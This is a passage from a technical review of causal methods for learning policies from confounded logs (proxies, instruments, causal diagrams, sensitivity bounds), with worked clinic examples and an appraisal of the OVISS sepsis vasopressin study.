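A model scores 0 if information about the treatment does not improve its predictions. The table covers 878 comparisons from trials that posted results in 2023 or later. Its middle columns show the fraction by which each model reduced squared error, relative to always predicting the average result.

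| Model | Treatment shown | Treatment hidden | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on past trials | 21% | 30% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 46% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 29% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% | 0.08 |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly benefited from knowing the treatment, and it kept most of its accuracy without that information, although all four models seem able to predict treatment effects if one looks only at the first column. The evidence that the two smaller models benefited is borderline. The statistical model did better without knowing the treatment, apparently because it had learned what results are usual for a given disease, measurement and type of comparison group.

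Koyun also changed the inputs directly. Swapping the treatment and comparison groups reversed the sign of Claude Sonnet 5's prediction in 86% of cases, as it should, but reversed the statistical model's in only 7%. Replacing the treatment with an unrelated drug, such as an allergy medicine in a heart trial, made Claude Sonnet 5's predictions worse than hiding the treatment did. A policy that ignored its input completely would pass every test in which its output should stay the same, including those on irrelevant road users. Koyun's tests complement those by checking that a model responds to what matters.

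A model can sometimes infer the hidden part of an input from the rest. From descriptions with the treatments removed, Claude Haiku 4.5 named the right class of drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The interventional skill scores therefore understate how much the treatment contributes. A language model may also have seen a trial's results during training. Koyun tested for this using trials completed after Llama's training data ended, but there were too few trials to draw a conclusion.

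For a cloned driver, the equivalent baseline is a model given only the driver's past actions. Wen and colleagues trained such a network to find which frames should get extra weight. For a reward model, a developer could train a copy that is given the two answers but not the prompt. If the full model picks the winning answer 75% of the time and the copy 70%, then the answers alone are enough to gain 20 of the 25 percentage points above chance. This would show that the log contains a shortcut, but not that the full model uses it. The developer could test that by giving the full model the same answers with a different prompt.

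### What a pass proves

A model that passes a test of irrelevant changes has passed only for those changes and the kinds of cases tested. If a policy's action stays the same in 100 randomly chosen cases, it could still change in up to about 3% of similar cases. The developer also has to pick features that were correlated with the human's choices in the log. A clone has little reason to learn anything from the last digit of a patient's record number, so changing that digit doesn't test whether the clone relies on the bedside alert.

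A clone can be confounded even if it ignores every irrelevant feature. For example, a clone of the driver who had heard the weather forecast might pass every test that removes pedestrians and parked cars from the scene, but still go too fast on an icy road because its inputs didn't include the forecast. Testing for reliance on irrelevant features can't detect this problem, but a negative control in the log might.

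### Calibrating a reward model

Schuemie and colleagues expect calibration to work outside drug safety wherever researchers can find suitable controls. A developer could follow the same steps with a reward model, but the calibration studies described above all used medical data or simulated patients, so they don't show how well calibration would work there.

The main difficulty is finding features that people could not have responded to but that share the biases of the features they could. Invisible formatting might work. Suppose a preference log contains answers from several chatbots, and each chatbot leaves its own traces in the text, such as extra spaces that voters can't see. If better chatbots happen to add more of these spaces, the spaces will appear to win votes. A developer could estimate the apparent effects of many such traces and fit a bell curve to them. The apparent effect of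 a visible feature, such as bullet points, would then count as evidence of a real effect only if it fell well outside that curve.

That would measure bias in the log. To measure the reward model's reliance on irrelevant details, the developer would edit the answers and see how their scores change. Suppose that 40 kinds of edit that no reader could notice change the score by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that adding a compliment to the user raises it by 0.5. The compliment's effect is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 1.3 standard deviations above the average for the unnoticeable edits. Since the edit is an experiment, it shows that the compliment does raise the score, but some of the unnoticeable edits raise it about as much.

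Invisible formatting, such as extra spaces, would be a poor control for some biases. It can detect bias that occurs because better chatbots have different habits, but not bias that occurs because clinicians ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers. If every chatbot answers clinicians and laypeople equally often, the extra spaces are unrelated to who is voting, so the control will show no sign of the second bias.

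## Correcting for hidden confounders with proxies, instruments and bounds

A negative control can reveal that a log omits something important. With two suitable controls, researchers can sometimes remove the resulting bias without measuring the missing variable. This method, called proximal causal inference, relies on proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about an unrecorded confounder. For example, a database may omit frailty but include falls and visits from home carers.

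### Two proxies for one hidden illness

In the invented clinic, half the patients are ill. The doctor treats all of them and nobody else, and the log doesn't record who is ill. A bedside alert S sounds for 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the well ones. The doctor treats 80% of patients whose alert sounds, but would treat only 50% if somebody switched the alert on for everyone.

Suppose the log also contains two proxies that the doctor never looks at. Z is a night nurse's note that the patient slept badly, which appears for 70% of the ill and 30% of the well. W is a blood reading that a machine sends straight to the record, which is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the well. Among the ill, and likewise among the well, S, Z and W are unrelated.

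Adjusting for both proxies in the ordinary way, as if they were the illness, lowers the estimate only from 0.8 to 0.63, because both proxies are sometimes wrong. Proximal inference uses Z to work out how to correct for the errors in W. Take 1,000 patients with the alert:

| | Z positive | Z negative |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 620 | 380 |
| Treated | 560 (90.3%) | 240 (63.2%) |
| W positive | 510 (82.3%) | 230 (60.5%) |

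All of these numbers are in the log. The next step is to find a score h(W), called a bridge function, whose average in each column equals that column's treatment rate:

0.177 × h(0) + 0.823 × h(1) = 0.903

0.395 × h(0) + 0.605 × h(1) = 0.632

The solution is h(0) = −0.125 and h(1) = 1.125. These are scores that cancel the errors in W, not probabilities, so one can be negative and the other above 1. Among the ill, W is positive 90% of the time, so the average score is 0.1 × (−0.125) + 0.9 × 1.125 = 1. Among the well, the average is 0. The scores match the doctor's decisions on average in both groups, although the calculation never used the illness itself.

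The last step is to average the score over all the patients, including those without the alert. W is positive for half of them, so

p(treat | do(S = 1)) = 0.5 × (−0.125) + 0.5 × 1.125 = 0.5

which is the right answer. Averaging over only the patients with the alert, 74% of whom have a positive W, would give 0.8 again. For patients without the alert, the same steps change 0.2 to 0.5. The corrected figures are equal, so the alert has no effect on what the doctor does.

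In general, for an action a and a state s, the bridge function has to satisfy

p(a | z, s) = Σ h(w, s) p(w | z, s)

for every value z of the first proxy, where the sum runs over the values w of the second. The answer is then

p(a | do(s)) = Σ h(w, s) p(w)

The proxy Z must not influence the doctor except through the illness or the recorded state. If the doctor read the nurse's notes, treatment rates would differ between the columns for a second reason, and the scores would be wrong. The proxy W must not depend on Z or S once the illness is fixed. These conditions resemble those for negative controls and are just as hard to confirm from the log.

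### Completeness and weak proxies

The equations must also contain enough information to determine the answer. If bad sleep were equally common among the ill and the well, both columns of the table would have the same percentages, leaving one equation for two unknowns. The formal requirement, called completeness, is that any difference in the hidden cause must show up in Z. Mathematically, any function of the hidden cause that averages zero at every value of Z must be zero everywhere.

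If the illness had three grades instead of two, a yes-or-no note about sleep could not distinguish all three, because some changes in the mix of grades would leave the share of bad sleepers the same. A proxy therefore needs at least as many values as the hidden cause. Nobody can check from the log alone whether a proxy has enough values, since the log doesn't show how many grades there are.

A proxy that barely meets the condition makes the estimate very sensitive to sampling error. Suppose bad sleep affected 52% of the ill and 48% of the well. Among patients with the alert, the share with a positive W would then differ between the two columns by only 2 percentage points. A sampling error of one point in that difference would move the final estimate from 0.5 to about 0.2 or 0.6, so weak proxies require very large logs.

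### CausIL

Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, turn this calculation into an imitation method called CausIL. They assume that the expert reacts to the current state and to a hidden condition from one step earlier. For example, a driver may judge from wheel slip how slippery the road was a moment ago. The previous recorded state serves as Z, and a noisy measurement of the hidden condition serves as W. For each state, the finished policy picks the action that the expert would take most often if somebody set that state:

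π(s) = the action a with the highest p(a | do(s))

Bo and Ghassami prove that the log determines this policy if the proxies meet the conditions above and every state can occur whatever the hidden condition. When all the variables are categories, the formula is the clinic calculation in matrix form:

P(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W)

For continuous variables, the method learns the bridge function by training two functions against each other. One outputs scores, and the other identifies values of Z and s at which those scores fail to predict the expert's action.

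The previous state can serve as Z only if it affects the expert's action solely through the current state and the hidden condition. An expert who responds to trends would violate this assumption unless the recorded state included the trend. For example, a doctor might treat falling blood pressure more urgently than steady low blood pressure.

Bo and Ghassami compared CausIL with two clones. One used only the current state, and the other also used the previous state and the noisy measurement. In a simulation with 100 to 1,000 training examples, the first clone got worse when the researchers changed how the hidden condition was related to the state, and the second got worse when they changed the measurement. CausIL's error barely changed in either case.

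They also used hourly records from real intensive care patients. The records don't include treatments, so the researchers simulated the doctor with a fixed rule. It chose one of three levels of circulatory support based on the patient's vital signs and previous level of lactate, a blood marker of illness severity. They hid the lactate from the learner and simulated a noisy measurement of it as the proxy. The vital signs and lactate levels were real, but the actions and the proxy came from formulas that met the method's independence conditions by design.

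CausIL made fewer errors than the clones under two kinds of shift. In one, the researchers reversed the measurement, so readings that had indicated high lactate now indicated low lactate. This drastic change predictably made the clone that used the measurement much worse, whereas CausIL's finished policy doesn't take the measurement as an input.

In the other, they tested only on patients whose lactate was in the top 10% and who had spent at least 12 hours in intensive care. CausIL's success here is harder to explain, because its target is guaranteed to stay the same only if the hidden condition is as common as before. Selecting the patients with the highest lactate completely changes how common it is. The result may depend on the rule the simulated doctor followed.

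### What the corrected policy gives up

As long as nothing has shifted, ignoring the alert discards useful evidence about who is ill. In the clinic, a policy based on CausIL's target therefore agrees with the doctor on only 50 of 100 patients, while a clone that follows the alert agrees on 80 and one that follows the blood reading agrees on 90.

The comparison reverses if the blood machine changes as drastically as the measurement did in the intensive care test. The clone that follows the reading then matches the doctor on only 10 patients in 100, while the corrected policy still matches on 50. The choice between them therefore depends on how likely the developer thinks such a change is. Bo and Ghassami accept that using the measurements usually helps when conditions stay the same.

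The calculation can be useful even if nobody deploys the corrected policy. The developer can tell from the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 that the alert is not the doctor's reason for treating, so the clone needs retesting whenever the clinic changes its sensors.

The bridge function can also work at another clinic that uses the same blood machine. Suppose 66% of the patients there have a positive W. Averaging the old scores gives 0.34 × (−0.125) + 0.66 × 1.125 = 0.7, which is right for a clinic where 70% of patients are ill. The developer needs no record of how doctors at the new clinic behave, provided that they treat for the same reasons.

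### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. The coin flip in a randomized trial is the ideal case. In imitation learning, the "treatment" is a feature of the state and the "outcome" is the expert's action.

Suppose the clinic fits half of its beds with the more sensitive sensor, which sounds for 80% of patients whether they are ill or well, and assigns patients to beds by chance. The alert then sounds for 50% of the patients in the old beds and 80% of those in the new ones. The doctor treats half of the patients in both. The alert's effect on treatment is the difference in treatment rates divided by the difference in alert rates:

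(0.5 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0

This is correct without any proxy for the illness, as long as the doctor doesn't treat patients differently because of the bed they are in.

Few logs contain such a convenient instrument. In *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, Swamy and colleagues (2022) write that "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free." They use an earlier state as the instrument when noise such as wind affects several actions in a row.

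The earlier example of the quadcopter pilot shows how this works. Suppose that at each step the pilot steers back by half of the aircraft's distance from the intended line, and that gusts of wind push the aircraft for two steps each:

aₜ = −0.5 sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

Here sₜ is the distance from the line, aₜ is the sideways movement in the log, and uₜ is a new gust, independent of the others, with mean 0 and variance 1. A gust that has pushed the aircraft to the left is often still blowing, so the pilot appears to tolerate being on the left. Ordinary regression of aₜ on sₜ gives a slope of −0.25, so a clone steers back only half as hard as the pilot did. In the same wind, its distance from the line has variance 8, compared with 4 for the pilot.

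The earlier position sₜ₋₁ affects sₜ, but neither of the gusts in aₜ had begun when the aircraft was there. It is therefore a valid instrument, and the corrected slope is

Cov(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) / Cov(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5

which is what the pilot was doing.

Swamy and colleagues developed two versions of this for nonlinear policies. One of them, DoubIL, which needs a simulator, starts by training a policy with ordinary behavioral cloning. It uses that policy and the simulator to draw a fresh next state from each recorded state, then trains a second policy to predict the recorded next action from the fresh state. Because the fresh state contains new noise, it no longer shares a confounder, such as a gust of wind, with the recorded action.

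ResiduIL needs only the log. It trains the policy against a second network that learns to predict the policy's errors from the previous state, and it adjusts the policy until the previous state no longer predicts them.

The researchers tested both methods on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, adding noise that lasted into the next action. Both methods came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did. On the walking robots, both nearly matched the expert's performance once they had enough data.

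Comparing the clone with the corrected policy also tests for this sort of confounding. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in a given state, the clone's action minus the corrected policy's action equals the average noise. For the quadcopter, the difference is −0.25s − (−0.5s) = 0.25s, so the wind distorts the log most when the aircraft is far from the line. If the instrument is valid, a large difference in a big dataset suggests correlated noise.

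Longer-lasting noise makes the correction less reliable, because the engineer has to use an older state as the instrument. In the quadcopter example, the correlation between the current position and the position one step earlier is 0.75, and it halves with each further step, falling below 0.05 at five steps. An instrument that weak has the same problem as a weak proxy, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

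### When the expert knew something too

The clone should ignore the wind's effects because the pilot wasn't responding to the wind on purpose, but it should try to infer the hidden illness because the doctor was responding to it. An earlier state isn't a valid instrument for removing the influence of a lasting illness, because the illness was already affecting that state.

Swamy gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign. If the other cars all slow down, the driving policy could use that as a cue to slow down too. But this requires a history of several steps, which creates a risk that the policy will copy its own past actions.

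*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) addresses both kinds of confounding together. Its example is airline ticket pricing. Staff know about seasonal demand and special events, which the log omits. Operating costs also affect prices, but the staff don't know these costs when they set their profit margins. A model that imitates the staff should infer the season and ignore the fluctuations in costs.

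Their method, DML-IL, assumes that the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus noise:

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, knowledgeₜ) + noiseₜ

The noise must be independent of noise from k or more steps earlier. The policy takes the whole history hₜ as its input, so that it can infer what the expert knew, and the history up to k steps ago serves as the instrument. Training looks for a policy π whose errors are unpredictable from that older history:

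E[ aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ ] = 0

DML-IL first learns a model that generates what might have happened in the k steps after hₜ₋ₖ. It then trains the policy on those generated histories to break the link with the noise in the recorded ones.

Shao and colleagues trained each method on 40 simulated runs of 500 steps. In the ticket-pricing task, DML-IL came closest to the expert's actions and earned the highest reward. ResiduIL, which they adapted to use the same instrument, removed much of the noise but couldn't infer the season. Plain cloning did little better than random pricing. A clone given the whole history did about as badly, so the history helped only when the method also dealt with the noise. The ranking was similar on three simulated robots that had to match a changing target speed, which the expert knew but the log omitted.

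DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. At k = 20 in the pricing task, DML-IL performed similarly to ResiduIL. Demand changed roughly every 30 steps, so a history that ended 20 steps earlier contained little information about current demand.

The developer also has to know k or an upper limit on it, and Shao and colleagues write that developers generally can't verify this from the data. The method requires the noise to be additive. Shao and colleagues consider it reasonable for drones and ticket sales, but not for healthcare, where confounding is typically more complicated.

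### Adjusting with a causal diagram

Proxies and instruments are unnecessary if the log already contains the right variables to adjust for. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) shows how to check for them with a causal diagram. The goal is a policy that earns the same reward as the expert, even though the log doesn't record the reward.

In one published example, drones film traffic from above. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which affects both what a driver does and what the driver ought to do. In the numerical version, a driver who can see the tail light always chooses the right action and earns a reward of 1. For any traffic situation visible in the footage, the light is on half the time, so the driver takes each of two actions half the time. A clone that copies these frequencies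 perfectly, but can't see the light, chooses the right action only half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5.

To run the test, the developer deletes the arrows that lead out of the action in the diagram, then looks for a set of recorded variables that blocks every remaining connection between the action and the reward. If such a set exists, a policy cloned from only those variables earns the expert's reward. If not, the diagram alone can't guarantee that imitation will succeed, but Zhang and colleagues show that particular patterns in the data can sometimes still make it possible.

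In the traffic example, no such set exists, because the unrecorded tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward. If the light affected the action but not the reward, a clone could safely ignore it. The clinic example has no such set either, because the illness affects both the treatment and the patient's health. No policy based on the alert alone is therefore guaranteed to match the doctor's results.

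The test is hard to apply to long tasks because the set of variables to adjust for can grow with every step. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, handle tasks of 1,000 or 2,000 steps by assuming that influences reach back at most k steps and that the same diagram applies throughout. They solve the problem once for k + 1 steps, then reuse that solution along the rest of the task.

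They also replace cloning with two reinforcement learning methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn, which infer what the expert was trying to achieve. Both require interaction with the environment during training, so a log alone isn't enough.

The tests used a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid robot in mazes. The ant's policy had no input for the direction its body faced, but it had a compass reading that the wind disturbed. The humanoid had a vibration sensor that picked up earth tremors. In the demonstrations, the readings from these sensors correlated with the expert's actions. The researchers then changed the wind or tremors and measured how often each policy reached its goal.

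| Maze | Expert | Plain cloning | Adjusted cloning | Adjusted SQIL | Adjusted IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

SQIL and IQ-Learn also failed almost completely without the adjustment, so a better learning algorithm was no substitute for it. The differences in the last row are too small to mean much.

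The adjusted and unadjusted versions of these two methods had earned similar rewards during training, when the wind and tremors were the same as in the demonstrations. The unadjusted versions sometimes looked better because the misleading sensor was still useful. A developer who tested only under those conditions would have had no warning.

The adjustment requires the correct diagram, which Tagor and colleagues had because they built the environments. They knew that the compass did not influence the expert, and much of the benefit came from leaving it out of the policy's input. For a real robot, someone would have to work out which sensors are misleading before the method could help.

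### Limits on what a hidden confounder could do

A log may have no adequate proxies, no valid instrument and no sufficient set of variables to adjust for. The data are then compatible with a range of answers, which researchers can calculate if they assume a limit on how strongly the hidden cause influenced people's choices.

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, expresses this limit as a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use it to choose treatment policies. If x is what the log records and u is the hidden cause, the model assumes that

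1/Γ ≤ odds(a | x) / odds(a | x, u) ≤ Γ

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). With Γ = 1, the hidden cause does not influence who gets the treatment. With Γ = 2, a patient whose chance of treatment is estimated from the records at 50% could really have had any chance from 33% to 67%.

The clinic example shows how this produces a range. The alert is again the treatment, and the doctor's decision is the outcome. The alert sounds for half of all patients, so the overall odds of an alert are 1. The odds are 4 among the ill and ¼ among the well, so the true Γ is 4. An analyst who can't see the illness but guesses Γ correctly knows that each patient had between a 20% and an 80% chance of an alert. Each patient with an alert should therefore stand in for between 1.25 and 5 patients.

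Of every 100 patients, 50 have the alert, and the doctor treats 40 of those. The estimate is lowest if the 40 treated patients count 1.25 times each and the 10 untreated ones count 5 times each. Both groups then stand for 50 patients, so the treatment rate is 50%. The estimate is highest if the untreated patients count only 1.25 times each. They then stand for 12.5 patients and the treated ones for the other 87.5. So

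0.5 ≤ p(treat | do(S = 1)) ≤ 0.875

The same reasoning gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 without the alert. The two ranges meet at 0.5, so the analyst can't rule out that the doctor ignores the alert, which is in fact the case.

If the analyst had assumed Γ = 2, the ranges would have been 0.7 to 0.85 with the alert and 0.15 to 0.3 without it. The analyst would have wrongly concluded that the doctor responds to the alert. The log is the same whichever Γ the analyst assumes, so the analyst has to choose Γ using other knowledge, such as how much doctors usually learn from talking to a patient.

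### Choosing for the worst case

The same model can guide the choice of a policy when the log includes outcomes. For each candidate policy, the method works out the worst average result that is compatible with the log and with Γ. It then picks the policy whose worst result is best:

π* = the policy π with the highest worst-case value

For example, suppose drug A's recovery rate is between 55% and 85%, and drug B's is between 60% and 70%. This rule picks drug B, although drug A may well be better.

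Kallus and Zhou developed an earlier method of this kind. Hess and colleagues derive a sharp formula for the worst case, meaning that no narrower limit would be valid under the same assumptions. They also show how to estimate it with as little random error as possible, and they test their method on simulated patients with different amounts of hidden confounding. The table shows how much each method's policy improved on random treatment, in units of the simulated outcome.

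| True Γ | Standard method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The standard method, which assumes no hidden confounding, did best when there was little of it. With more confounding, it was barely better than random treatment, while the sharp worst-case method kept much more of its advantage. Both worst-case methods used the correct Γ in these runs. In another test, where the true Γ was 7, the sharp method still beat the standard one when the researchers set Γ as high as 100.

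They also used data from the International Stroke Trial, in which patients got aspirin, heparin, both or neither at random. To add confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure. They then removed blood pressure from the data. With Γ = 24, their method found the best policy of those compared.

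That setting is surprisingly high, because deletions of this size correspond to a Γ of only about 2 or 3 if the four treatments were about equally common. The researchers could tell that 24 worked best by checking against the randomized data, which a hospital with only its own records would not have.

Medicine often has an existing standard of care to compare a new policy with. Hess and colleagues extend their method to calculate the worst-case difference between the two. If the new policy is better even in the worst case, by more than the margin for sampling error, it is very likely an improvement, provided that Γ is large enough. If it isn't, the hospital has a reason to keep its current practice until it has better evidence.

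Researchers can also combine these approaches. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) uses instruments, negative controls and proxies from several datasets when no single dataset is enough. The method also chooses policies pessimistically to account for uncertainty from limited data, but this doesn't protect against an invalid instrument or proxy. The evidence so far comes from proofs and numerical experiments.

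### Which assumptions the data can test

The experts in the imitation experiments above were all computer programs or formulas, and the researchers knew how the confounding arose. A developer with a log of real human behavior would have to judge whether the assumptions hold.

| Method | Main assumptions | Can the log test them? |
|---|---|---|
| Two proxies (CausIL) | Both proxies reflect the hidden cause well enough, and neither has a forbidden link to the state or action | It can show whether the proxies are weakly related, but can't confirm that the forbidden links are absent |
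| Earlier state as instrument (DoubIL, ResiduIL) | Noise adds to the action and fades within a known time, and the expert had no relevant hidden knowledge | It can show how strong the instrument is, but generally can't confirm how long the noise lasts |
| Earlier history as instrument (DML-IL) | Noise adds to the action and fades within k steps, and the history reveals what the expert knew | It can show how strong the instrument is, but generally can't confirm k |
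| Adjustment from a diagram | The diagram is correct | It can contradict some diagrams, but many different diagrams fit the same data |
| Marginal sensitivity model | The hidden cause changes the odds of treatment by a factor of at most Γ | No |

Extra data can sometimes help test an assumption. If the nurse in the clinic recorded sleep as good, fair or bad, there would be three equations for the two unknown scores. If no pair of scores came close to satisfying all three in a large log, at least one assumption would have to be wrong. But a pair could satisfy all three even when an assumption is false, for example if the doctor responded to the blood reading as well as to the illness.

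## Sepsis treatment policies learned from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, its most severe form, blood pressure falls so low that vital organs may get too little blood. Doctors treat the low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They adjust these treatments hour by hour, and intensive care units record most of what they do, so researchers have used sepsis to test whether offline reinforcement learning can find better treatment rules than the ones doctors follow. Because the learned rules recommend drugs, researchers have also held them to the standards of drug studies, and a randomized trial has tested the main idea behind one of them.

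### The AI Clinician

The best-known early policy, the AI Clinician, learned from hospital records when to raise or lower doses of fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues, who published it in 2018, concluded that its choices were better on average than those of human clinicians. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) covers 21 papers of this kind from the previous decade. One team estimated that following its policy for blood sugar would cut deaths within 90 days from 31% to 24.7%. That figure came from simulated patients, and Liu and colleagues called for tests in real clinical settings.

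Gottesman and colleagues were among the early critics. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites them for the objection that the usual scores are insensitive to the causal logic of a treatment. For example, doctors give the highest vasopressor doses to the sickest patients, so if the recorded state doesn't fully capture how sick a patient is, a policy can learn that high doses are dangerous.

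### How the OVISS policy learned

Doctors usually begin treating septic shock with a vasopressor called norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. Nobody knows exactly when to add it. In the most prominent recent example, a study known as OVISS, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to make this one decision (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*).

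They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. They divided each patient's stay into hours, for up to 120 hours after shock began. The state consisted of 14 hourly features, including blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, urine output, lactate, and SOFA, an organ failure score from 0 to 24. Each hour, the policy chose whether to start vasopressin.

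The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal written for intensive care doctors, lists the rewards. A patient's death subtracted 20 points and each hour of survival added 1. Improvements in lactate, blood pressure or norepinephrine dose over the next few hours also added 1 point each, and an improvement in the SOFA score added 3. Each hour of delay multiplied a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward 69 hours away counted half as much as an immediate one.

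The training method, fitted Q-iteration, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. This is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the current hour, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in that state. The method starts with a rough guess at Q, uses the formula to compute a better target for every hour in the log, trains a model to predict those targets, and repeats. The finished policy picks the action with the higher value.

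Taking the maximum is unreliable where overlap is poor. If doctors almost never started vasopressin in some state, the estimated value of doing so there is mostly guesswork, and the maximum will select a guess that is too high. The Bottom Line points out that OVISS included no penalty for choosing actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

The policy favored starting vasopressin earlier and in many more patients. The table compares it with what doctors did at the 227 outside hospitals. Norepinephrine doses here and below are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

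| | Doctors | OVISS policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

### Estimating how well a policy would have done

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the results of one policy from records made under another. Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which applies the reweighting described earlier to a whole series of decisions. Each patient i gets a weight

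Wᵢ = product over all hours of π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the new policy and π₀ is the doctors' own. If Rᵢ is the patient's total reward, then

estimated value = Σ WᵢRᵢ / Σ Wᵢ

Suppose the policy recommends waiting three hours and starting vasopressin in the fourth. If doctors had a 90% chance of waiting in each of the first three hours and a 10% chance of starting in the fourth, a patient treated this way would count 1 / (0.9³ × 0.1) = 13.7 times. A patient who got vasopressin an hour later would not count at all. In OVISS, among 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it at some point, only 338 (14%) got it in the recommended hour.

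By this measure, the policy earned 31 more points of reward than the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). For the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the interval was much wider and included zero. The Bottom Line objects that the method gives little weight to cases in which the policy and the doctor disagreed. These are probably the difficult cases, where doctors most need advice.

The study's best-known result came from a separate analysis of deaths. For each hour, the researchers recorded whether the doctor's action matched the policy's, and they used weights to adjust for differences in the patients' recorded conditions. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). This is an association between deaths and agreement with the policy. Agreement is not itself a treatment, because it includes both giving vasopressin when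 the policy recommended it and withholding it when the policy didn't. However, *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the mortality reduction projected if the model had guided treatment, and CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents it as an effect of earlier treatment.

A smaller study shows how such a comparison can mislead. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25, later than OVISS typically recommends. Here too, patients whose care matched the protocol died less often (30.6% compared with 52.6%). But the reported percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients in the matching group got no vasopressin because they never needed that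 much norepinephrine, so they were probably less ill to begin with. Although the difference persisted after adjustment for recorded severity, de Nadal warns that confounding could still explain it.

### The E-value

The OVISS records omitted the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. To judge how much such omissions could matter, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, a measure that VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond what the analysis already adjusted for, to fully explain away an association.

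The calculation starts with a limit on confounding. If a hidden factor has a risk ratio of a with the treatment and b with the outcome, it can create an apparent risk ratio of at most

a × b / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b both equal to E, and the whole expression equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

This formula needs a risk ratio above 1, while OVISS reported an odds ratio below 1. Death was common in these patients, so the odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio, and the usual approximation is to take its square root. The steps are:

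1. √0.81 = 0.90
2. 1 / 0.90 = 1.11
3. 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

A hidden factor could therefore account for the whole association if it made death 1.46 times as likely and were 1.46 times as common among patients whose care departed from the policy. Slow control of the infection might be such a factor. A factor of exactly this strength would be enough only if it affected every patient in the departing group and 68% of the others. If it affected fewer patients in the departing group, it would have to be stronger. But a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant, because the same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of only 1.27.

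The E-value works in the opposite direction from the marginal sensitivity model described earlier. It starts from the result and calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain it away. Neither method can show whether such a factor exists. Murray and colleagues think an E-value of 1.46 means that fairly small unrecorded differences could influence the result, and they name antibiotics, bacterial cultures, control of the infection and other vasopressors as important omissions.

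Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two negative controls. The first tested whether agreement with the policy predicted dying in an odd-numbered time block rather than an even-numbered one, and gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). This is a poor test for confounding, because severe illness doesn't make odd-numbered blocks more deadly than even ones. The second replaced the policy with a rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, and gave an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). But if early vasopressin saves lives, this rule should help too, so it isn't clearly a negative control. The lack of any apparent benefit may be slight evidence against earlier treatment being better.

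### Weak comparisons and arbitrary rewards

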